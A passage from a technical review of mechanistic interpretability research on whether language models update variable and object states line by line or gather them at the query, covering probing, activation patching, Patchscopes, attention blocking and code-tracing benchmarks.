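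The researchers trained two kinds of linear probes on the hidden state of the final word, "the". The first kind predicted where each object was, choosing among the seven boxes and "not present". These probes should succeed for every box if the model keeps a full state in its latest hidden state. The second kind predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question asks about. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained further on code, the all-box probes stayed below 30% accuracy on objects that the text mentions, compared with about 12% for guessing, while the queried-box probes reached almost 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

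The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because if seven boxes held one object each, a probe that always answered "no" would be right six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues give two better measures in an appendix. The queried-box probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified were actually there. Guessing would do far worse, since a box holds at most three of the 100 possible objects. The model therefore does have information about the queried box, though the probes recover it imperfectly.

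By the final word, "the", the prompt has already identified which box matters, so the model may not represent the full state there. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop after the last operation, where a model that updates line by line should represent the complete state and the question has not yet appeared. The probes did worse there than at "the".

After the question arrives, the model seems to combine the operations on the queried box in parallel, rather than work through them one at a time, each in a later layer than the last. If it worked through them one at a time, probes for the box's earlier contents should peak in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Instead, the earlier contents were less decodable than the final ones, at roughly the same layers.

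The main weakness of these experiments is that the models were poor at the task. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents in 12.6% of texts with one operation on the queried box, 28.5% with two and 2.4% with seven. Probes may therefore fail to decode a state because the model did not track it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% for one operation and 56.3% for two, rising to 91.3% and 73.7% when the prompt included two solved examples. The all-box probes used prompts without examples, so they did not test Llama-3.1-70B in the setting where it performed best. Poor task performance affects the comparison of earlier and final contents less, because that comparison includes only texts the model answered correctly.

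### A state spread over many tokens

A model could spread the full state across several vectors, storing the contents of each box at the latest mention of that box. A probe trained to recover every box from one token's vector would miss this. In code, the model could likewise store each variable's current value at the end of its latest assignment.

Tang and colleagues tested this by training probes on the box number in each operation. The probes had to predict everything in that box up to that point, including objects from earlier sentences. The results were poor compared with those at the end of the question:

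| Model and token | Objects in the box that the probes found | Objects placed there that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 63% | 57% |

However, these probes used only the last layer, because probes on the final word had worked best around there. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which is the answer at the final word but usually a full stop at a box number in the middle of a text. If the model stores a box's contents at the box number for later use, they are more likely to be in earlier layers, where later tokens can still read them through attention. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which examined how models retrieve paired items from text, places the information that connects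 the items in layers 6 to 19, depending on the type of connection. In CodeLlama-13B itself, Tang and colleagues' probes for removed objects worked best around layers 5 to 10.

Those other probes partly answer the objection. They show that the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" carries information about the jar's removal, but that later sentences do not. The early layers contain a separate record of each change. Together, these records are enough to work out the state, but the model still has to combine them when the question arrives, which is much closer to gathering than to updating. Probes for the full contents of each box, trained on all layers, would settle the matter more directly.

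### Following a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) approaches the same question by intervening on the model instead of training probes to read the state. In its texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of Boxes R and S, and the model is then asked what Box R contains. The two Gemma models always preferred the right object and Llama 3.1 8B did so 99% of the time, so poor performance isn't a concern for these three. Llama 3.2 3B did so 71% of the time.

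The researchers used patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another, and checked whether the answer changed. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went straight from the original word "sock" to the colon before the answer. If the model had rewritten the state at the swap, that information should have passed through the tokens for Box R after the swap. Information about the boxes did pass through the swap sentence. The model seems to leave information about the objects in its original position and use the swap to work out which position to read from.

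Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap and compared the effect with patching the final colon. Patching the colon had a stronger effect, but this would be true under either hypothesis, since everything the model uses for its answer has to reach that token. Patching the full stop mainly affected the answer about one box. This result is more useful, because a complete new state at the full stop should have affected the answers about both swapped boxes.

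The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are units that work in parallel within a layer's attention component. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the same number of random heads. One group of heads passes on a position. When they gave these heads the attention pattern from a text that required a different position, the model shifted strongly toward the object at that position in the original text.

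This is good evidence for gathering, and it doesn't depend on what a linear probe can find. But Oh and Demberg's texts contain a single relevant swap, and only one extension adds a distractor swap. The answer is also always a word in the text, so the model can look it up. It can't look up the 1 that line 3 of the example program assigns to `a`, because that 1 isn't written in the program.

Tang and colleagues point to the same difference. Earlier researchers found that small models trained specifically to combine a series of rearrangements build up the result through their layers. Tang and colleagues' models did not, and they suspect this is because the texts name every object explicitly, which makes intermediate states unnecessary. Computing values early is much more useful to a model when later lines of a program depend on them.

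### The removal tag

A model that gathers every object mentioned with Box 2 would wrongly include a jar that somebody has since removed, because the words "the jar is in Box 2" stay in the text. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles this by marking the object with what they call a removal tag.

The first sign of the tag came from the model's ranking of possible next words. Removing an object from the queried box correctly lowered its rank relative to the other objects in the text. Removing an object from a different box also lowered its rank, though less. To find the tag, the researchers trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed, and the probes could do this both at the word for the object and at the box number. The researchers then erased the information that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing it at the object,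 but not at the box number, brought the removed object back into the model's answer.

The tag that the model uses therefore belongs to the object alone. It marks the jar as gone, but not as gone from Box 2 in particular. The original texts could not reveal this, because each object occurred in only one box, so an object missing from its box was missing everywhere. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the difference matters. The table shows how often the models left out an object that was in the queried box:

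| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it did so in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 50% of Llama-3.1-70B's, which were few. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the order of events, since the model also has to recognize that the second operation overrides the first.

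A model that updated the state after every sentence would not be expected to make these mistakes. They were predicted from the model's internals before they appeared, which is some of the strongest evidence in the paper, especially for CodeLlama-13B. The larger model almost always handled the returned peach correctly, so it must take the order of operations into account, either by updating a state or by gathering information more accurately.

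### What each hypothesis predicts for the overwritten variable

The returned peach is the closest of these cases to line 3 of the example program, where `a` gets a second value. In both, the latest operation must override earlier ones. None of the three groups tested a variable whose numeric value changes, so their experiments don't test the predictions for `a`.

Any record of the old value stays on line 1 under either hypothesis, so the useful places to probe are further on:

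| Test | Updating line by line | Gathering at the query |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for `a` at the end of line 3 | Finds 1, whatever the program prints | May find nothing, or only the parts of `b - 4` |
| Insert `d = 7` after line 3 and probe for `a` at the end of the new line | Finds 1, if the latest token carries the full state | Finds nothing, since the new line doesn't involve `a` |
| Change the last line to `print(b)` and probe for the second value of `a` at the final token | Finds 1, if the latest token carries the full state | Finds nothing, since `b` doesn't depend on it |

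The first test is the least decisive because line 3 mentions `b`, which can prompt the model to look up its value there, much as a question would. A model might therefore compute the 1 on line 3 without keeping a full state. The second and third tests avoid this problem because neither the added line nor `print(b)` requires the second value of `a`. If a probe can decode the 1 at the end of line 3 but not at the end of `d = 7`, the model has computed the value and left it at line 3, where later tokens can access it.

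The printed answer is less informative because the wrong answer 8 could come from either a model that gathers but uses line 1 instead of line 3, or a model that updates line by line but fails to apply the update on line 3.

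## Testing whether the model uses a decoded value

A probe shows that a hidden state contains information about a value, but the model may not use that information to get its answer. Suppose the example program had an extra line, `d = 7`. A probe could easily recover the 7 at the end of that line, even though `c` doesn't depend on `d`. Similarly, even if a probe recovers the value of `b`, 5, at the end of line 2, the model might ignore it and start again from line 1 when it reaches `print(c)`.

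*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models that process sentences encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' hidden states no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them, so a low probe score doesn't prove that a hidden state is irrelevant.

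Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to code in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Their prompts contain lines such as `KEY1 = [apple]` and `KEY2 = [banana]`, separated by filler text, and end with a question about one key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it gave another of the roughly 50 candidate words. On those errors, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, while guessing among all the candidates would succeed 2% of the time. That baseline is probably too low. If the hidden state showed which two words were in the prompt, a probe could succeed by choosing the one the model was not about to output, even if the model had never connected the right word to the right key.

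### Patching from a matched program

The most direct test is to change the value inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. Patching does this with hidden states from a second program that differs in one constant. Changing `a = 3` to `a = 4` in the example makes `b` 6 and the second value of `a` 2, so the program prints 8 instead of 6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure, which works as follows here:

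1. Run the model on the program with `a = 4` and save the hidden states of every token on line 2 after a chosen layer.
2. Run it on the original program and, after the same layer, replace the hidden states on line 2 with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the answer.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

Line 2 has the same text in both programs, so its hidden states can differ only in what they have taken from line 1. Before the first layer they are identical, and a patch there must leave the answer at 6. After later layers, three answers are informative:

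| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 8 | Lines 3 and 4 both use what the model stored on line 2 |
| 7 | Only one of those lines uses the patched information |
| 6 | The model gets `b` from somewhere else, or the patch came too early or too late |

The 7 can arise from the timing of the patch. In the earlier example with invented layer numbers, the 5 is present on line 2 after layer 10, and line 3 uses it in layer 11. A patch after layer 10 can affect both later lines. A patch after layer 14 is too late to affect line 3, where the model has already computed 1 for `a`, but line 4 may still use the 6, which gives 1 + 6 = 7.

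A model also answers 8 if it uses the old value of `a` on line 4, so a patch that only disrupted the update on line 3 could look like a success. Changing the constant to 2 instead of 4 avoids this, because the matched program then prints 4.

The patch would also produce 8 if the hidden states on line 2 contained only a copied 4 and the instruction to add 2, and the model computed the sum at later tokens. To show that the model uses the 6 itself, an experimenter can patch only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads for `b`, leaving everything else on line 2 unchanged.

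### How a small model follows a chain of assignments

Wu and colleagues (ICML 2025) applied both kinds of patch to their small model. Each 17-line program consists of 16 assignments without arithmetic, followed by a query such as `#z:`. The answer is one to four assignments away from the query, in equal proportions. The other lines are distractors, some of which branch off the chain that leads to the answer. The generator favored extending chains that were already long, so that the model couldn't succeed by finding the longest chain.

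The model has 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 450,000 programs, and the training data contained no ordinary code or English. Its final accuracy on 49,000 test programs was over 99.9%.

The model reached that accuracy in three phases. During the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned the shortcuts for lines 1 and 2. It was then right for over 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. These shortcuts worked well because the long chains tended to start near the top of the program. A second jump began around step 14,000, and in the last phase, from step 34,000 to 105,400, the model followed chains of every length. Training runs from six random starting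 points went through the same phases.

To see how the final model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched hidden states one token at a time. In one program, the chain is `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`. The patches that produced the new digit were on the right-hand sides of these three assignments, and then on the query line. Across many programs, the assignments were important in layers 6 to 9, and those further along the chain became important later, so the value moves along the chain from one line to the next.

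They also patched individual attention heads, using only programs where the answer was below line 2. Head 6.5 (head 5 of layer 6) was mainly responsible for the first link in the chain, and head 7.7 also contributed. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handled the second and third links, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved the value to the token where the model answers. Head 8.3 was involved in both the second and third links, which suggests that the model represents a value in a similar way at different points in the chain.

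The account is less complete for longer chains. Some patches on chains of four assignments failed to trace the value past the second assignment, although the model still answered almost all such programs correctly.

The line 1 shortcut survived in the final model, while the line 2 shortcut largely disappeared. Throughout training, when the answer was on line 1, patching layer 2 at the colon that ends the query changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The model had copied the number directly to the colon instead of passing it along the chain. The final model overrides this shortcut when the answer is on another line. Wu and colleagues also tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The 99.9% accuracy therefore includes many answers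 from a rule that works only for programs of about the length used in training.

The model also did well on chains of up to 13 assignments, again as long as the answer wasn't near the top. This is less impressive if those programs also had 16 assignments, because at most three lines would then lie outside the chain, leaving few other numbers to choose from.

For the narrower patch, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to find the parts of the hidden state that encode numbers and variable names. They reduced each 512-dimensional vector to 256 components, from which the classifiers selected 10 for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping only the number components between programs produced the intended answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses the encoding the classifiers found.

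By contrast, Wu and colleagues' probes for the whole program state, placed at the end of each line, did badly. At the best layer, they recovered the correct value for 31% of assigned variables and the complete state for 8.9% of lines. One line in 16 (6.25%) is a first line, after which the complete state is only one variable's value. The small model seems to carry the relevant values along the chain without keeping the full state in any one vector.

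### Moving a hidden state into another prompt

A second test checks whether the model's own remaining layers can turn a hidden state into the right output. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) provides a general method for this, which inserts the hidden state into a different prompt that encourages the model to put the state's contents into words.

For the example, run the program and save the hidden state at the end of line 2 after layer 12. Then run the same model on a prompt that contains none of the code, such as `4 → 4; 9 → 9; 2 → 2; ? →`. After layer 12, replace the hidden state of the question mark with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish. If the model outputs 5, the value of `b` is usable. In symbols, where *h* comes from the program, *g* from the new prompt, and *f* is an optional transformation that is usually left out when both prompts run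 on the same model:

```
g(question mark, layer 12)  ←  f( h(end of line 2, layer 12) )
```

Unlike a probe, this test needs no training data or fixed list of possible answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that it did significantly better than probes on six of 12 tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five. Chen and colleagues used a version of it on code to separate values the model can use from those that can only be decoded.

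In the new prompt, the remaining layers can no longer look up anything on line 1 or line 2 of the program, but they can still calculate. If the hidden state contains a 3 and an instruction to add 2, the model might do the addition after the move. An answer of 5 therefore shows that the hidden state contains enough to produce the value, not that it already contains the value.

The test also doesn't show that the model uses this hidden state when it runs the original program, since later lines may never attend to it. Conversely, the test could miss a value that matters if the 5 is stored in a form that the model can use at line 3 but can't easily print. Testing whether the value affects the program's answer requires patching within the program.

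### Blocking attention between lines

A third test is to block attention between chosen tokens, since attention is the only way for information to move from one token to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method to find out when facts about a sentence's subject reach the last token. It blocked attention over several neighboring layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%.

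To block a connection, an experimenter sets its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes. The connection then has a weight of zero, and the remaining weights increase proportionally so that they sum to 1. If a token's weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, blocking the first would change the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

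In the example program, blocking line 3 from attending to line 2 would help show whether the model updates values line by line or gathers them at the query. The block prevents the model from computing `b - 4` on line 3, so if the answer is still 6, the model must be able to compute the second value of `a` later. If the answer changes, the model probably needs to compute that value on line 3. Blocking line 4 and everything after it from attending to line 1 tests whether the model uses the old value of `a`. A model that uses the new value shouldn't need line 1 by then, unless it is recomputing everything from the start.

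Information can still pass between two tokens through a third when attention between them is blocked. In one experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms*, some of the information from a word in the question had already moved to the next token. Accuracy fell to 6% only when both that token and the last token were blocked from attending to the word. Blocking line 4 from attending to line 2 in the example has the same weakness, because line 3 mentions `b` and may hold a copy of its value.

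Blocking any connection also disturbs the model, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares each block with blocks on other connections in the same layers. In the example, the experimenter could put `d = 7` at the top of the program and block line 3 from attending to it, which should not change the answer. Placing the extra line between lines 2 and 3 would be a mistake because its tokens could carry information about `b`.

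### Unnatural activations

After the patch in the example, the model has 3 on line 1 and 6 on line 2, a combination that no real run of this program would produce. The problem is worse when an experimenter replaces only part of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with vectors that all lie within a circle of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, 1.41*r* from its center.

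The difference between a patched vector and natural ones often doesn't matter, because later layers ignore it. But the patched vector might also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary input, and that pathway might happen to produce the predicted answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such pathways in four pretrained models to test how well researchers could detect this. Measuring how far a patched vector was from natural ones did little to identify the patches that worked through a planted pathway. On a task with gendered pronouns, those patches were often closer to natural vectors than legitimate patches were.

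Results from models without planted pathways were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, though in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one combination of task and method. That method trains a patch to change the answer while preventing it from using the directions that carry the real signal, so it is much more likely than a direct copy from a matched program to exploit an odd pathway. These figures may be too low, because Liu and Chen's check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

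### Redundant copies

If the model stores `b` in two places, patching one of them may leave the answer at 6, even though the model normally uses both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that testing components one at a time systematically misses causes of this kind. Some attention heads also act as backups that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component usually still has a visible but smaller effect.

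The result of a patch can depend on its direction. If later layers need only one good copy of a value, corrupting either of two copies in a correct run changes nothing, while restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the answer. If they need two different values, as line 4 needs `a` and `b`, corrupting either value changes the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as separate tests, with corruption testing what is necessary and restoration testing what is sufficient. An experimenter who suspects copies can also patch several tokens together.

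### The choice of metric

Recording only the final answer can hide a patch that moved the model most of the way toward 8. Most researchers therefore also compare logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax. For the example, the usual measure is:

```
D        = logit(8) - logit(6)
recovery = [ D(patched) - D(original) ] / [ D(matched) - D(original) ]
```

Suppose *D* is −4 for the original program, 4 for the matched program and 2 after the patch. The recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. But a patch that scrambled the output, leaving 6 and 8 equally likely, would have a recovery of 0.5 without carrying any information about `b`. The measure also leaves out 7, the expected answer if only one of the later lines uses the patched value. Checking each logit separately deals with both problems.

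Probabilities have different flaws. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Results also depend on how the experimenter creates the second run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping words for similar ones with adding random noise to them. On factual questions, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped words. They recommend swaps, which keep the input realistic. The matched program with `a = 4` is a swap of this kind.

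### Code with conflicting cues

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (July 2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues show what these choices mean for ordinary-looking code. They wrote 45 short Python functions and two altered versions of each. One version changed a comment or name so that it no longer matched the code, such as "even" to "odd". The other changed the code instead, such as a 0 to a 1. The changes kept the number of tokens the same so that the programs stayed aligned for patching.

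Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict each function's output. Misleading comments or names reduced their accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched what the comment or name suggested. The drop is partly due to how the programs were selected, because each altered version had to mislead at least one of the models.

Abdelsalam and colleagues then patched hidden states between matching and conflicting versions. Recovery was highest at three kinds of token, each in different layers:

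| Where they patched | Typical best layer | Median best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are almost inevitable, because patching the changed tokens in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the text, and the last token must contain the answer by the final layers. The middle row is the main finding. In one program, information about the word "odd" had reached the `0` in the code that checks whether a number is even. Half of the runs had at most one such token.

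However, the score of 0.52 for these tokens is the highest across all layers, and a scrambled output could score about the same if the model favored each version's own answer equally strongly. Scrambling is unlikely with such similar programs, but the score can't rule it out. Recovery also becomes unstable when the model responds to both versions in almost the same way. The researchers required a difference of at least 0.1 logits between the versions and counted tokens with a recovery of 0.3 or more. A patch could pass both thresholds by shifting *D* by only 0.03, which changes the odds between the two answers by 3%. They report that stricter and looser thresholds gave a similar pattern.

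### From small models to pretrained ones

Wu and colleagues showed that a standard transformer can learn to pass values along a chain of assignments, but not that a model pretrained on ordinary text and code does so. Their small model was trained on a single task, with one token per character and thousands of examples of every kind of chain. Ordinary pretraining puts much less pressure on a model to develop attention heads for this purpose, and a pretrained model may combine several methods.

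In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer also learned to combine lookup with arithmetic, as the example program requires. Attention fetched the values of two variables, and a feed-forward component added them, with the sum wrapping around at a fixed number. A larger model could plausibly handle `c = a + b` the same way, but this needs testing in each model.

Pretrained models can solve even simple lookup tasks in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gave three models prompts about two people living in different cities and asked where one person lives. Pythia 1B answered correctly 49% of the time, OLMo 1B 79%, and OLMoE 91%. In Pythia, the attention heads selected by the search attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one. OLMoE relied on different heads, which attend to the previous token.

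Patching can show whether a pretrained model uses an intermediate value on a particular problem. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested this on problems that apply one function to the result of another. It took the hidden state where the first result was usually clearest and replaced it with one from a problem with a different first result. This changed the output much more on problems where the model's hidden states had clearly shown the first result than on problems where they hadn't. The same model can therefore use an intermediate value on one problem and bypass it on another, so an experimenter needs to patch the same programs the probe was tested on.

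## Loops, branches and function calls

In straight-line code, an experimenter can probe for a variable's value at the end of the line that sets it. This doesn't carry over to loops, because the model reads the loop body once, however many times it would run. The program below puts lines 2 and 3 of the example program in a loop and starts `a` at 7 instead of 3:

```
a = 7
for i in range(3):
    b = a + 2
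    a = b - 4
c = a + b
print(c)
```

| Iteration | i | b | a at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The third iteration starts with `a` at 3, as the original program does, so this version also prints 6. But the `4` at the end of the loop body is a single token, and `a` takes three different values there, so no token corresponds to the second iteration alone.

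The order of the lines causes another problem. In the second iteration, `b = a + 2` needs the value that the line below it gave to `a` in the first. Attention can't look ahead to that line when the model processes `b = a + 2`, so the model can work through the first iteration as it reads the body but can finish later iterations only at the end of the body or at later tokens.

Function calls and branches also make reading order differ from execution order. If a program defines `handle(x)` as `x + 2` and later calls `handle(5)`, the model reads the addition before it reads the value of `x`. If the program calls the function again with a different argument, `x` has a different value in each call. The model reads both branches of an `if`/`else` statement although only one runs, so a probe might find a value that is never part of the program state.

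### What to probe for in a loop

An experimenter could train a probe on any of these targets:

| Target | Label in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of `a` | 1 | A formula can give it without running the loop |
| Value of `a` after iteration *k* | 5, 3 or 1 | No token belongs to iteration *k* |
| Number of iterations | 3 | It appears in the text |

Each iteration lowers `a` by 2, so a model could get the final value from 7 − 2 × 3. To show that the model goes through the iterations, a probe would also have to find the intermediate values 5 and 3, ideally with the 5 in earlier layers than the 3. The model can easily copy the number of iterations from `range(3)`. Replacing the `for` line with `while a > 1:` prevents this, because the loop still runs three times but the program no longer contains a 3.

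The counter `i` is a poor target for a probe because it is 0 during the first iteration in every program of this kind, so the label never varies.

### Six families of programs

Chen and colleagues compared loops, branches and calls with simpler code in 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their benchmark contains 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families. Value-tracking programs pass a digit unchanged through functions, containers or methods. Arithmetic programs carry out two to four operations, and conditional programs choose between branches. Function-call programs change a value inside each of up to three nested functions. Loop programs run two to four iterations, and unrolled programs do the same calculations with the loop body written out once per iteration.

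The researchers applied two tests to the final token's hidden state at every layer. A linear probe tested whether the answer was decodable, and context-stripped decoding, a version of Patchscopes, tested whether it was usable. The second test uses a new prompt containing only the program's closing comment, such as `# The value of result is "`. The researchers subtracted the scores that this comment produces by itself, to remove any general preference for particular digits. The answer counts as usable if the correct digit then has the highest score.

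Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers. On average, the probe was first right 14% of the way through the layers, and both tests were first right at the same layer 50% of the way through. For programs that reached both points, the points were 10.7 layers apart on average. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing" and believe that the model already has the answer during it, but not yet in a form it can use.

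### Whether the answer is decodable so early

The 14% figure is the average depth of the first success among 28 probes, so chance successes can lower it. Average accuracy in the early layers was at least 20%. If each probe were independently right 20% of the time, the first success would come at about layer 4 on average, counting from 0, which is close to the reported average of 3.9.

The loop results are even harder to take at face value. The median first success was at layer 0, so the probe was right at the first layer in about half of the loop programs, but a model is very unlikely to run a loop in one layer.

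In one of the three kinds of loop program, the probe may be supplying the answer itself. These programs start a total at *s*, which is between 0 and 4, and add up the values of `i` for *n* iterations. With two, three or four iterations, the answer is *s* + 1, *s* + 3 or *s* + 6. Only 14 combinations of *s* and *n* give a single-digit answer, and they account for about 1,350 programs. Chen and colleagues split the programs individually, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the same combinations almost certainly occur in both sets under different names. A probe that reads *s* and *n* from the hidden state can then supply the answer even if the model has not computed the total.

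Some conditional programs may have a similar problem. For programs with several `if` statements in a row, the first success came 6% of the way through the layers, compared with 19% to 24% for the other two kinds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can partly work out the value before it has evaluated every condition. But in their published example, the answer is how many of three conditions hold, so it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes it easier to guess.

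Resampling the programs 10,000 times gave narrow confidence intervals for these averages, within 0.5% of the model's depth. This shows that other programs from the same generators would give similar averages, but it can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. The probability that the probe gives to the right digit starts near 10% and is clearly higher by the average first success. The hidden state therefore contains something relevant by then, though this could be just the starting value and number of iterations.

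The two tests can't both be right before the probe is right, so the order of the two events isn't a finding in itself. There is better evidence that answers become usable fairly late, because context-stripped decoding relies on the model's own layers, which nobody trained to extract answers from these programs. The two tests were first right together at a median of layer 21 for value tracking and layer 19 for conditionals, function calls and unrolled programs. The averages for these families are only 13.6 to 15.7, which would be expected if some early matches were luck.

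### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sort the programs into four outcomes:

- Resolved: both tests were right at the same layer, and so was the model's output.
- Overprocessed: both tests were right at the same layer, but the output was wrong.
- Misresolved: the tests were never right together, and context-stripped decoding settled on one digit, giving it an average probability of at least 50% over the last quarter of the layers.
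- Unresolved: the tests were never right together, and no digit reached 50%.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the 2.7% of programs for which the probe was wrong at every layer:

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Conditional | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
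| Unrolled | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Function call | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| All | 41.5% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 23.7% |

The model's overall accuracy, about 46%, is slightly higher than the share of programs resolved because the model also answered correctly in 17.7% of the programs where the tests were never correct at the same time.

"Overprocessed" is the most questionable label, because it implies that the model had the answer and then lost it. Across all 16 models, about 30% of programs have this label. When Chen and colleagues also required the probe to give its chosen digit a probability of at least 30%, the share fell by about 21 percentage points, and nearly all of those programs became "unresolved". Most overprocessed cases therefore depend on a layer where the probe gave its chosen digit a probability below 30%. The share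 of programs labeled "resolved" is much more reliable, since it changed by only 2.3 points.

### More calls, operations and iterations

Each family varies three features, with three levels for each. This table shows the share resolved as the programs get longer or more deeply nested:

| Family | What increases | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | Depth, 1 to 3 | 77.5% | 71.5% | 63.4% |
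| Conditional | Branches, 1 to 3 | 76.1% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Function call | Call depth, 1 to 3 | 61.1% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| Arithmetic | Operations, 2 to 4 | 42.6% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Loop | Iterations, 2 to 4 | 36.2% | 45.1% | 24.9% |
| Unrolled | Iterations, 2 to 4 | 46.1% | 27.9% | 11.8% |

Function calls have by far the steepest decline. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the indirection of the calls, but value-tracking programs also pass values through up to three levels, in some cases nested functions, and still do well. The main difference is that function-call programs change the value on the way. Programs with three operations but without this nesting also do better, at 22.3%, so the difficulty seems to come from combining nesting with changes to the value. The comparison is imperfect because some function-call programs also put a branch inside each function. Those were resolved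 only 10.8% of the time, compared with 38.7% when the functions just added or subtracted.

At a call depth of three, the model answered about 5% of programs correctly, which is worse than choosing digits at random. Yet 37.1% were labeled overprocessed. If that label were accurate, the model would have had a usable answer in about 40% of programs at this depth and then lost it in 15 out of 16 of those cases. A simpler explanation is that the probe and context-stripped decoding were sometimes both right at the same layer by chance. If the probe is right half the time and context-stripped decoding is right one time in ten, both would be right at 5% of layers. At least one layer would then match in 30% of programs if the 28 layers behaved like seven independent blocks, or in 76% if they were all independent.

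Conditionals hold up better, but the model often chose the wrong branch with confidence when the conditions were Boolean flags. It misresolved 18.5% of those programs, compared with about 6% when the conditions compared numbers or checked membership of a list. Some of the flag programs also change a flag between checks. This is a simplified version of one:

```
x, y, z = True, False, True
count = 0
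if x:
    count = count + 1
    y = not y
if not y:
    count = count + 1
    z = not z
if z:
    count = count + 1
```

The first check succeeds and changes `y` to `True`, so the second fails. The third succeeds, and `count` ends at 2. Getting the right answer is not evidence that a model tracked the flags, because a model that missed the change to `y` would also get 2. It would treat the second check as successful, set `z` to `False` and skip the third check.

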